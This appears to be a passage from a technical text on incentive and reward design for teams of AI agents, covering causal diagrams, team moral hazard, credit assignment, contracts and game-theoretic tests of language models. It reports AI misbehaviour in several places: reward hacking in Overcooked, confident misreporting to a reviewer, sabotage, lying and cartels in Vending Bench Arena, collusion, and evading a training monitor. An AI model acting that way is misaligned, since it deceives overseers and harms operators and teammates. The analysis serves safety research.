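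This earlier game matters most when rivals can change their agents quickly. For a single firm with a fixed team it adds little.

### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

A table of payoffs shows what an agent gains from an action but not how the action leads to that gain. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to show this. A diagram has chance nodes for facts about the world, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and payoff nodes for what the agent is trying to maximize. An arrow into a chance or payoff node means that one thing affects another. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses these diagrams to formalize its problem.

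Suppose a reviewer now scores one of the checkers. The agent's decision $D$ is whether to check its part of the program and how to word its report. The decision affects the quality $Q$ of the part and the tone $R$ of the report. Both affect the reviewer's verdict $V$, which determines the score $U$. Whether the part had a fault to begin with, $F$, also affects its quality. The effort of checking is a separate payoff node $C$. The arrows are

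$$D \to Q \to V \to U, \qquad D \to R \to V, \qquad F \to Q, \qquad D \to C.$$

Everitt and colleagues show that, in a diagram with one decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable if and only if some path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to a payoff. Quality, tone and verdict all lie on such paths. The original fault doesn't, because no arrow leads to it from the decision. The agent would benefit if the fault had never existed, but it can't make that happen.

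Some numbers show what the path through tone can do. A favorable verdict is worth 5 points and checking costs 2. Confident wording costs nothing, and it raises the chance of a favorable verdict from 90 to 95 percent for a checked part and from 40 to 80 percent for an unchecked one. The agent's expected payoffs are:

| | Plain report | Confident report |
|---|---|---|
| **Checks** | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| **Skips** | 2.0 | 4.0 |

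The agent does best by skipping the check and writing confidently. The operator can remove the arrow from tone to verdict by having the reviewer read only the code. There is then no path from tone to the score, so the agent has no reason to polish its report, and it gets 2.5 for checking and 2.0 for skipping.

The verdict is on a path in both versions of the diagram. In the repaired version, the agent can influence the verdict only by doing better work, which is what the operator wants. So an analyst needs to look at the whole path, not just the variables the test picks out.

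### Putting several agents in one diagram

So far, the reviewer has been a fixed part of the agent's surroundings. If the reviewer is a language model with its own incentives, the diagram needs separate decision and payoff nodes for it. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced diagrams of this kind. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) calls them the first synthesis of game theory with Judea Pearl's work on causation. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) developed them into causal games, which can also show what happens when someone changes the system.

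A causal game adds a node for each agent's decision rule, meaning what it would do given whatever it might observe. Arrows between these nodes show whose rule matters to whom. Suppose the reviewer reads the code with probability $r$ and otherwise goes by the report. A checker that writes confidently does better by checking if

$$2.5r + 2.75(1 - r) > 2r + 4(1 - r),$$

that is, if $r$ is above 5/7. How often the reviewer should read the code depends in turn on how often checkers skip. Each rule affects the other, so the arrows between them form a loop, and there may be several equilibria.

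The extra nodes also distinguish changes that agents know about from changes they don't. If the operator secretly makes the reviewer read all the code, the checker keeps skipping and its expected payoff falls to 2. If the operator announces the change first, the checker starts checking and gets 2.5. A secret trial would therefore show how many faults the reviewer catches, but not how the announced rule would change the checker's work.

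Hammond, Fox and colleagues apply the distinction to a British proposal to ban home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. Their simplified model has two insurers and uses market data. Without the ban, new customers pay £206 and renewing customers £244. If the insurers know about the ban when they set prices, one charges everybody £288 and the other £250, because they earn more from customers who won't switch than they would by competing for new ones. The average customer's gain from being insured falls from £52 to about £23. If the regulator also removes the £38 cost of switching, both insurers charge £224 and the gain rises to £72.

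Any causal game can be converted into an equivalent game tree, but the tree may be exponentially larger. A tree is easier to read than a causal game when play can unfold in very different ways, for instance when one move ends the game and another leads to several more rounds.

The path test covers a single agent making a single decision, and Hammond, Fox and colleagues leave the important step of extending it to several agents for future work. Some single-agent results are known to fail when there are several agents. For example, extra information never hurts an agent acting alone, but it can hurt an agent in a game if the others know it has the information.

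### Where the diagrams can mislead

A correct test gives a wrong answer when the diagram is wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Since users' opinions lie on a path from its recommendations to the clicks, the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. They propose rewarding predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of the user's original preferences. Kenton and colleagues object that developers usually train such a model on past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations changed people. The reward then still depends on that influence, even though the diagram has no path for it. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the prediction must not include these changes, but the diagram doesn't show whether it does.

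Leaving out an agent can cause similar errors. In actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues show that if the modeler draws only the critic as an agent, the path test finds no incentive to influence the world or the reward, though in practice the system tries to influence both. Their own procedure for finding agents by experiment treats agents with the same payoff as one agent, which is a limitation when analyzing teams.

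Even a correct diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. If confident wording raised an unchecked part's chances only from 40 to 45 percent, skipping would earn at most 2.25 and the agent would check, even though the arrows would be the same. The diagram can rule an incentive out, but finding out whether a possible incentive changes behavior takes numbers or an experiment.

Open-ended language is even harder to represent in a game. Kenton and colleagues advise that the values of each variable should cover every possibility without overlapping, and that the modeler should know how to measure and change the variable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, so a modeler has to group them into types such as "plain" and "confident". A poor grouping can hide the action that matters. For example, an honest report and a false one may have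 identical wording, so a modeler who groups actions by their text will treat them as the same action.

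## Rewarding agents for joint work

Once an operator has written down its agents' game, it can change it by choosing what each agent gets for the joint result. Dividing team value equally is the obvious rule, but it can discourage useful work. For the four checkers, each check adds 6 points to team value and takes 2 points from the checker. With equal shares, the checker gets back only 6/4 = 1.5 points, so it loses half a point by checking, whatever the others do. As a result, nobody checks, and the team misses a net gain of 16 points.

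*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) is the classic treatment of this free-rider problem. An effort that adds $g$ to team value and costs $c$ is worth making when $g > c$, but an agent with a share $s$ makes it only when $sg > c$. With four equal shares and a cost of 2 points, agents skip every worthwhile check that adds less than 8 points. With 80 equal shares, they skip every worthwhile check that adds less than 160.

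### Why no exact division works

Holmstrom proved that unequal shares, or shares that change with the total, don't help as long as each agent's reward depends only on team value and the rewards always add up to it. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) fills in the details of the proof, whose main step also works for the four checkers. Team value is 24 if all four check and 18 if one skips, and the total doesn't show which agent skipped. To deter every agent from skipping, the rule must give each one at least 2 points less at 18 than at 24. Total reward must then fall by at least 8 points, but team value falls by only 6.

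This argument would not apply to a check that added 8 points or more, but it always applies when agents can vary their effort by small amounts. At the best level of effort, a little more would add exactly what it costs. If one agent does slightly less, team value therefore falls by about as much as that agent saves, but to deter all $n$ agents, total reward would have to fall by about $n$ times that amount. For example, suppose four agents each choose an effort $a$, which adds $a$ to team value and costs the agent $a^2/2$. The net gain is largest, at 2, when every agent chooses $a = 1$. With equal shares, each agent chooses $a = 1/4$, and the net gain is 0.875.

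Measuring output in more than one way can solve the problem. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that if there are $m$ separate measures of output and each of $n$ agents chooses one level of effort, an exact division that leads to efficient effort almost always exists when $m > n/(n-1)$, so two measures are enough for four agents. With two measures, such as faults found and running time, the pattern of a shortfall helps identify who caused it. The rule can then move reward from the agent that probably caused the shortfall to the others, instead of cutting everyone's reward.

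The operator can also choose not to divide the full team value among the agents. Border describes a rule that gives each agent a bonus above its cost if team value reaches its best level, and nothing otherwise. Suppose each agent gets 3 points if team value is 24. If the others check, an agent gains 1 point by checking and nothing by skipping, so all four checking is an equilibrium. The operator keeps the other 12 points. Holmstrom saw this as a reason for firms to have a principal, since somebody has to keep what the agents don't get. But nobody checking is also an equilibrium, because a lone checker loses 2 points and gets no bonus. The operator would also profit if one agent failed, because it would keep 18 points instead of 12.

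*Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that when agents dislike risk, a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them after a bad result, can work where other exact divisions fail. For the checkers, a team value of 18 might trigger a random draw in which three agents lose 10 points each and the fourth gets 48. The average is still 4.5 points per agent, so an agent that cares only about averages would skip checking, while a sufficiently cautious one would check to avoid the draw. Standard training maximizes average reward, so this threat probably has little effect on agents whose payoffs come from training.

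The limit on exact division matters most when rewards are money. In training, a reward is just a number, so a developer can give each of the four agents the full 24 points without needing a supply of 96. The limit also applies when agents draw tokens from a fixed budget, or when the operator renews only some of the agents.

### Giving each agent the right credit

If every agent gets the whole team value, the checker gains 6 points of reward from a check and gives up 2, so all four have the right incentive. But each agent's reward also depends on everything its teammates do. If the other three each check half the time, their choices give the reward a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, nearly as much as the 6 points the agent controls. In a team of 168 agents, the standard deviation is about 39 points. An agent that learns by trial and error then needs a great many trials to discover that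 checking is worthwhile.

A team of 168 appears in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, part of a line of work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. Each agent repeatedly chose which night to visit a bar, and the experiment compared several ways of rewarding the choice. Wolpert and Tumer's remedy for the noise is the difference reward,

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}),$$

where $G$ is team value, $z$ is what all the agents did, and $z_{-i}$ is the same without agent $i$'s actions. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does, so any change in its behavior that raises $D_i$ raises team value by the same amount. As *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains, the subtraction removes some of the noise from other agents and leaves the effect of the agent's own actions. In the checkers' case it removes all the noise. An agent's difference reward is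 6 if it checks and 0 if it skips.

*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that a designer can subtract any term from the team value and still give the agent the right incentive, as long as the term doesn't depend on the agent's own move. One alternative is to subtract the average team value over all the moves the agent could have made. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, agents learn even more easily from this version than from the simpler difference reward, but it is harder to calculate, and the difference reward is already far easier to learn from than a shared reward.

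The four checkers' difference rewards add up to 24, the team value. This is consistent with Holmstrom's result, which covers rewards that depend only on the total. To calculate a difference reward, the operator has to know what each agent did, or work out what the program would be worth without that agent.

The calculation has to remove everything the agent did, including any harm. Suppose one check is enough to make the program safe, and a teammate has already added one. An agent deletes the teammate's check and adds its own. If the operator removes only the agent's check, the program seems worth nothing without the agent, so the agent gets 6 points. Removing the deletion too restores the teammate's check. The program is then worth 6 points with or without the agent, so the agent gets nothing.

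### When one check is enough

The Shapley value, which comes from Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative games in the 1950s, is another way to assign credit. It averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could have joined the team:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, and $v(S)$ is the team value when only the agents in $S$ contribute. Shapley values always add up to the team value, so an operator can use them to divide what the team produces among the agents. If every check adds 6 points, each checker's Shapley value is 6, the same as its difference reward.

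The two methods differ when work overlaps. Suppose the first check adds 6 points and further checks add nothing:

| Number of agents that check | Difference reward for each | Shapley value for each | Team value minus all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.5 | −2 |

Checking uses 2 points of an agent's effort. With difference rewards, a lone checker gets 6 points, and an agent that joins it gets nothing, so it loses 2. In any stable outcome where no agent chooses at random, exactly one agent checks, which is also best for the team. With Shapley values, a second checker gets 3 points, so it joins for a net gain of 1. Those 3 points come out of the first checker's reward, and the team wastes the 2 points of effort spent on the second check. A third checker would break even.

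Difference rewards don't settle which agent checks. If four identical agents decide at the same time and cannot communicate, they may each check with the same probability, which is about 31 percent in equilibrium. In 23 percent of cases, no agent checks, and the team's average net gain falls from 4 points to about 2.2. The operator could avoid this loss by assigning one agent to check.

When agents' work is complementary, their difference rewards can add up to far more than the team produces. If the program is worth 24 points with all four checks and nothing with fewer, each agent's difference reward is 24, for a total of 96. Each agent's Shapley value is 6, for a total of 24. An operator that pays in money might therefore prefer Shapley values, while a developer who only needs a training signal might prefer difference rewards, which are also easier to calculate. For a team of 80, difference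 rewards require 80 comparisons. Exact Shapley values can require the worth of $2^{80}$ (about $10^{24}$) possible teams, so in practice a designer has to estimate them from a sample.

### Rewards along the way

All these rewards depend on results, and a team that is still learning may rarely get any. Developers therefore often add rewards for intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. This can backfire, because a checker that gets a point for every file it opens may score highest by opening and closing the same file repeatedly.

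Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and rewards a move from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent that gains a point by opening a file loses it again by closing the file. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, note that shaping of this form preserves the best strategies of a single agent and the Nash equilibria of a group. This also limits what it can do. If the only equilibrium is one where nobody checks, potential-based shaping leaves it in place. It can help agents find a good equilibrium but cannot create one.

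In practice, most shaping uses simple bonuses without this guarantee. Urgun and Gungor studied them in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen with two cooks. In one layout, a counter separates the cooks, so one has to pass ingredients to the other, who puts them in the pot. Only a soup with three onions earns anything, and the cooks split its 20 points. The simulator also has built-in bonuses, such as 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot, which go to the cook who performs the action. Teams earned an average of 0.4 points per episode with these bonuses, and 65.6 when the cooks shared them equally.

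A second comparison started with a better set of rewards, which gave the cook at the pot 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5 for each ingredient put in the pot. Urgun and Gungor then gave all 6 points to the cook at the pot. The team's total reward per ingredient stayed the same, but useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, and earnings fell by 67.7 points to 0.4.

The supplier would still have received 10 points for every good soup, so it had a reason to pass ingredients, but it seems not to have received feedback early enough to learn this. If so, good play was still in both cooks' interest, and the supplier just failed to learn it. The result also depends on training each agent on its own reward. Many methods train the whole team on one combined reward, and then it makes no difference which agent gets the credit.

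Urgun and Gungor also had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write and revise the reward program. A separate diagnostic program replayed recorded situations and compared each cook's reward for acting with its reward for standing still. It showed that the built-in bonuses gave a cook 5 points more for picking up a worthless soup than for standing still. Teams had learned to exploit this. In 150 test episodes they delivered 407 soups, all worthless, and 386 of them contained a single onion.

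Penalizing the worthless soups stopped teams from making them, but the teams then earned nothing. Changing who got the credit made the most difference. When the language model added shared credit for useful ingredients, earnings rose to 110.7 in a trial run. They reached 128.7 when it also credited the supplier each time a cook collected a good soup.

In five new training runs, teams with the final reward program averaged 87.2 points, compared with 37.3 for teams with the program that the same model wrote without the diagnostics. Teams with shared built-in bonuses averaged 65.6 points. The final program's lead over them could be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −8.8 to 50.3. In a second kitchen, the model dealt with the same flaw without the diagnostics, and its program earned 372.1 points, nearly as many as the 380.4 earned by the program written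 with them. Each search for a reward program ran only once, so it is hard to tell how reliably the diagnostics help.

### Paying for hidden effort

When an operator can see results but not effort, it can offer a contract that attaches a payment to each outcome. Providers of language models usually charge by the token or by subscription instead, which ties payment to use. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give an example in which the outcome is worth 0, 1 or 7 points to the operator:

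| Agent's action | Cost to agent | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| High effort | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

Payments cannot be negative. The best contract pays 3 points for the outcome worth 7 and nothing for the others. The agent then expects a net 0.5 points from either level of effort and, by assumption, breaks the tie in the operator's favor. The operator keeps $6 - 2.5 = 3.5$ points on average. A linear contract, which pays a fixed share $\alpha$ of the outcome's value, leaves the operator at most 3 points on average, which $\alpha = 1/2$ achieves.

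The gap can be much larger. Dütting and colleagues report that with $n$ possible actions, the best linear contract may yield as little as $1/n$ of what the best contract yields. But to find the best contract, the operator has to know every action, cost and probability, and small errors in these can change which contract is best.

Carroll proved in 2015 that linear contracts give the operator the best guarantee when the agent may have actions the operator doesn't know about. If the agent's share is $\alpha$, the operator keeps $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ points for every point it pays the agent, so any unknown action that pays the agent well also brings the operator something. In the example with $\alpha = 1/2$, the agent gets a net 1 point from known actions. It will switch only to an action that pays at least 1, which also gives the operator at least 1. Under the contract that pays only for the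 outcome worth 7, the agent would switch for anything above 0.5. It would therefore take a costless action with slightly more than a one-in-six chance of that outcome, leaving the operator with only about 0.67. The best linear guarantee, about 1.07 points, comes from giving the agent a 58 percent share.

Linear contracts are also easier to learn by trial and error. If the operator in the example sets the share at 51 percent instead of 50, it keeps 2.94 points instead of 3. If it sets the share at 49 percent, the agent chooses some effort over high effort, and the operator keeps only 2.04. An operator that is unsure of the best share therefore loses little by setting it slightly too high. With linear contracts, the average loss per round can shrink roughly in proportion to $S^{-1/3}$ over $S$ rounds. With ten outcomes and a free choice of payment for each, it can shrink no faster than about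 $S^{-1/12}$ in the worst case. Over a million rounds, $S^{-1/3}$ is 1/100 and $S^{-1/12}$ is about 1/3.

AISI points out that Carroll's result assumes no action can severely harm the operator, which is risky to assume for AI agents. Suppose an action takes the agent no effort and has a 40 percent chance of the outcome worth 7 points and a 60 percent chance of sabotage that loses the operator 100. If the agent gets half of the outcome's value and its reward can't be negative, it expects 1.4 points from this action, more than the 1 point it gets from honest effort. The operator expects to lose 58.6. A developer can use negative rewards in training, and an agent that bore half of the loss would avoid this action, but this works only if somebody detects the sabotage.

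Linear contracts become expensive for teams. Suppose the checkers' program is worth 24 points if it works and nothing if it fails, and each check raises the chance that it works by a quarter. Dütting and colleagues show that the smallest share that makes an agent work is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{c_i}{\Delta_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the agent's cost and $\Delta_i$ is what its effort adds to the expected value of the project. For each checker that is 2/6, or one third. Four such shares come to 4/3 of what the program is worth, so the operator would lose money. It does best by contracting with one or two agents, which leaves it 4 points in either case, and it gives up much of the 16 that the full team could produce. Border's bonus doesn't solve this, because the operator sees only success or failure, and paying a bonus for success amounts to paying a share.

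### Contracts for agents that learn

An agent's work usually takes many steps, and what it does now affects what it can earn later. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) extends contracts to this case. At every step, the principal observes the situation and offers a payment for each possible outcome, and the agent chooses an action the principal cannot see. The procedure alternates between training the agent to respond to the current contracts and improving the contracts based on its responses. In a game with $T$ steps, it needs at most $T + 1$ rounds to find a subgame-perfect equilibrium, where both sides play their best from every point in the game onward. It gets the last step right first and works backward. In small random games, the learned contracts brought the principal within 1 to 2 percent of its best payoff.

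A harder test used the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. Each agent gets 1 point for a coin of its own color and 0.2 for one of the other's, so an agent that also takes the other's coins gains less than the other loses. The principal was a neural network trained to maximize the agents' combined score with the smallest possible payments. It recommended an action to each agent and set payments intended to make that action best whatever the other agent did.

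The agents matched the combined score of fully cooperative agents, with payments of just over 30 percent of that score. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch under the finished contracts. These agents followed the recommendations in about 80 to 90 percent of situations and did about as well. Paying agents a fixed share of the combined score, for the same total, worked much less well. The result is evidence that targeted payments can total less than uniform ones, but it doesn't cover hidden effort in a team, because the contracts depended directly on what both agents did.

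Agents can also make the payments. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a binding transfer of reward, which takes effect only if every agent accepts it. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Without a contract, both defect. Under a contract that makes a defector transfer 1.5 to the other agent, both get −1.5 if only one defects. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both accept the contract because it leaves them with −1 each instead of −2.

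A contract like this would also solve the four checkers' problem. With equal shares of team value, each agent loses 0.5 by checking. If any agent that skips its check has to give 1 point to the others, each agent gains 0.5 by checking, and the rewards still add up to team value. Unlike Holmstrom's rules, this contract requires the team to know who skipped.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, if agents can see everything and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the group's total payoff. The agent that proposes the contract keeps the entire gain, so the others are no better off than without it. The result may not hold if two or more agents can propose contracts, because an agent may steer the game to be in a stronger position when another agent makes an offer.

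They tested the idea in five games with two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only while somebody keeps a river clean, and a contract pays for each piece of waste removed. In their training method, agents first practice under randomly chosen contracts, then learn which contracts to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, this method almost always did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents. The exception was a two-agent game with so much space that the agents hardly got in each other's way. Agents that could only give each other voluntary gifts did worse, as theory predicts, because gifts cannot change a game's equilibria.

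The designers wrote the form of each contract by hand, so the agents chose little more than an amount. The software changed the agents' rewards automatically, which made it impossible for them to break a contract, but outside a simulation somebody would have to enforce it.

Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, asks how an operator can set payments when it doesn't know the agent's payoffs and the agent is still learning. In the first phase, the operator searches for the smallest payment that makes the agent choose action $a$ in situation $s$,

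$$\tau_s^*(a) = \max_{a'}\,[Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)],$$

where $Q$ is the agent's expected long-run payoff. For a checker that loses 2 points by checking, the operator might know only that the payment lies between 0 and 6. It offers 3, and the agent checks. It offers 1.5, and the agent skips. After six such steps, it knows the payment to within 0.1. In practice, the operator has to repeat each offer many times, because an agent that is still learning makes mistakes.

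In the second phase, the operator uses these payments to steer the agent while learning which actions leave the operator with the most after paying. Since each payment equals what the agent gives up, the operator's best action is also best for the two combined. Helou proves that their average joint loss relative to the best possible outcome shrinks toward zero if each situation comes up often enough and the agent's regret grows slowly enough.

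A checker that knew the operator was searching could refuse an offer of 3 points in the hope of getting 5 later. Helou's theorem rules this out through its regret condition, which assumes that the agent responds nearly as well as possible to any sequence of offers. That may not hold for a capable agent that knows what the operator is doing. The paper's simulation tests only a fixed subsidy, not the two-phase scheme. The subsidy led a simple learning agent to pollute less and raised the joint payoff.

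### A public-goods reward for language models

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, applied a reward for joint work to three small language models that answer a question in turn. Each model sees either the previous answer or all the earlier ones, and the last model's answer counts as the team's. The reward for model $i$ is

$$R_i = -\ell_i + \frac{\rho}{n}\,C - P\,\mathbf{1}[C < B] + \gamma_c\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,C.$$

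Here $\ell_i$ measures the resources the model uses, such as tokens, $C$ is the score of the final answer, and $c_i$ is the score of the model's own answer. Every model receives a penalty $P$ if the final score is below a threshold $B$. The last term, weighted by $\gamma_c$, rewards a model for its own good work when the team also does well.

Liang and colleagues prove that, for large enough values of $\rho$, $\gamma_c$ and $P$, there is exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every model contributes and the team succeeds. Part of this result comes from their assumption that no model can contribute nothing. They give every answer a score above zero because a language model always writes something when prompted. The theorem also requires $\rho/n$ to be larger than any model's cost of improving its answer slightly. For the four checkers, a similar requirement would be $1.5\rho > 2$,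 or $\rho > 4/3$. The rewards would then add up to more than the team produces, which a developer can allow in training.

In a test on grade-school math problems, three different models that could see only the previous answer got 79 percent right without the mechanism and 93 percent with it. Three copies of the strongest model improved from 77 to 94 percent. On a test of general knowledge, the gains ranged from 1 to 12 percentage points across the four setups. These comparisons don't separate the effect of this reward from the effect of the training that comes with it, so it would be useful to compare against a team trained on the final score alone.

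The order of the models mattered more than the mechanism did. Under the same conditions, the team got 95 percent of the math problems right with the best order, but as few as 66 percent with the smallest model last. Dividing the reward differently cannot make up for giving the last and most important job to the weakest model.

### Side effects of training agents together

Rewards for joint work can also affect how agents behave in other situations. Anderson expects different side effects from cooperative, relative and competitive training, though most of these predictions still lack controlled tests.

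In cooperative training, developers may teach an agent to work as a subagent that takes tasks from a coordinating agent. OpenAI believes such training helped cause its agents to defer to each other in the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Agents that readily drop their own task for one from the group are useful in a team but easier to draw into collusion. Limits on tokens and turns also push agents to communicate briefly, possibly in ways that people find hard to read.

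Relative training rewards an agent for doing better than its teammates. Holmstrom found that such comparisons are valuable only for the information they provide. If the whole program becomes harder to check one week, comparing the checkers helps an operator distinguish bad luck from low effort. But comparison also gives an agent a reason to harm its teammates. Suppose each checker's reward is the value of its own check minus the average value of the other three. An agent that ruins a teammate's 6-point check gains 2 points, and the team loses 6. Anderson also expects agents to hide work to protect their credit for it, which is a milder response to the same incentive.

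Competitive training could teach agents to exploit others and seek power over them. Some direct evidence comes from Vending Bench Arena, a simulated competition between businesses, where Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behavior to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training. Anderson adds that training agents to resist manipulation may also make them resist changes to their current goal, and so harder for people to correct.

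A developer might try to prevent these side effects by having another language model penalize bad behavior during training. Anderson doubts this would be enough. As long as cheating a teammate or taking credit for its work brings a high reward, training also favors agents that do it too subtly for that model to detect.

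## Testing whether agents respond to payoffs

A reward changes what an agent does only if the agent acts on payoffs. Suppose an operator gives the four checkers 3 points for each check, each check uses up 2 points, and all four check. They may be responding to the reward, or training may have made them careful enough to check without one. The operator can test this by cutting the reward to 1 point and changing nothing else. Agents that respond to the reward will stop checking, while careful ones will continue. Trying several rewards would show whether the agents switch near 2 points, as the theory predicts. If they don't, calculating the right reward won't help.

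It also helps to make a change that should have no effect. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the best choice, and *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses this as a test in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) made both kinds of change in a game where models learn how similar the other player is to them. Multiplying all the payoffs made no qualitative difference. When cooperating gave the other player a larger benefit but took the same amount from the cooperator, models began to cooperate at lower levels of similarity. That makes sense for an agent that expects a similar player to make the same choice, because it then gains more from cooperating.

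### Paying for someone else's safety

A stricter test is to predict exactly where an agent should switch. Dane Malenfant's *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* does this with the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Two agents each have a case with four options. Each agent can see what its own options are worth, but one option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. In one example, the first agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the one worth 13 is unsafe, so the right choice is the one worth 8.

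Each agent first chooses between two kinds of work. It can answer an easy question about its own case, such as which option is worth least, and earn 0.35. Or it can give up that reward and pay a query cost to learn which of the other agent's options is unsafe. An agent that has queried can then post an anonymous warning on a shared board. Finally, each agent picks an option in its own case and earns 0.15 if the pick is right. If both picks are right, the agents divide a team reward of 1 point.

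With equal shares and a query cost of 0.10, the payoffs are as follows, assuming that agents pass on and use what they learn and choose wrongly without a warning:

| | Second queries | Second answers question |
|---|---|---|
| **First queries** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **First answers question** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Both agents querying is an equilibrium, and so is neither querying. An agent gains by querying only if it thinks the other is more than 90 percent likely to query. An agent that never queries may therefore understand its payoffs but doubt that its partner will query.

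To remove this doubt, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always queries, posts a correct warning and acts on any warning it gets. The agent's own pick is then right whatever it does. If its share of the team reward is $s$ and the query cost is $k$, it gets $0.15 + s - k$ by querying and $0.15 + 0.35$ by answering the question. It should query when

$$s > 0.35 + k.$$

This is Holmstrom's condition again, with the lost 0.35 counted as part of the cost. At a query cost of 0.20, the agent needs a share of 0.55, so an equal share of 0.5 is too small. The agent would get 0.45 by querying and 0.50 by answering, but its partner would get 0.65 more if the agent queried.

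### Which models switch where they should

Malenfant tested five models on 67 combinations of share and query cost, with 45 decisions for each, or 3,015 decisions per model. Another 1,005 questions per model checked that it knew which action paid more, and every model got at least 99.7 percent of them right. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model queried:

| Model | All cases where querying pays less | Pays 0.05 less | Pays the same | Pays 0.05 more |
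|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 68.9 | 100 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3 | 14.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 |
| Fable 5 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

Sol, Nemotron and Opus switch close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.024 and 0.030 across nine query costs. The differences between these errors mean little, because Malenfant estimated the switching points from shares 0.05 apart. The errors mostly reflect what each model does when the two actions have equal payoffs. Muse and Fable queried more than half the time in every combination, so they have no switching point to compare with the prediction. Muse still queried more as its share rose.

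The test is also easy in one respect. The prompt showed the model both payoffs and told it to maximize its own, so a model could pass by picking the larger number. Sol behaved differently in the full game, where both agents were models and carried out the whole sequence themselves. With equal shares and a query cost of 0.20, it never queried in the scripted test but queried 77.8 percent of the time in the full game. Its full-game rate fell to 70 percent at a cost of 0.30 and to 4.4 percent at 0.40.

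Sol clearly responds to the cost in the full game, but it switches at a higher cost than a purely self-interested agent would. Above a cost of 0.15, an agent with an equal share does better by answering the question than by querying, even if its partner is certain to query. But up to a cost of 0.30, both agents do better if both query than if neither does. Sol's behavior fits the 0.30 threshold better, as if it were choosing for both agents. An analyst who assumes that Sol considers only its own move could therefore mispredict it even with the right payoffs.

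The models differ similarly in larger teams. A team of ten earns the team reward only if all ten agents choose correctly. At a query cost of 0.10, querying therefore raises an agent's expected payoff only if that agent expects each of the others to query with a probability of at least about 99 percent. Opus queried 90 percent of the time in pairs but only 14.7 percent of the time in teams of ten, where Sol still queried 96 percent of the time.

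### When an agent pays more than it should

Fable queried in 97.9 percent of the decisions where querying lowered its own payoff, and Opus did so in 46.3 percent. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they understood them. Fable's behavior was at least consistent with one of its explanations, in which it compared the two payoffs and refused to "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain."

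An operator would often welcome this. At a query cost of 0.20 and equal shares, Fable gives up 0.05 and its partner gains 0.65. A team of such agents might do its checks without a bonus, so the operator would have no moral hazard to solve.

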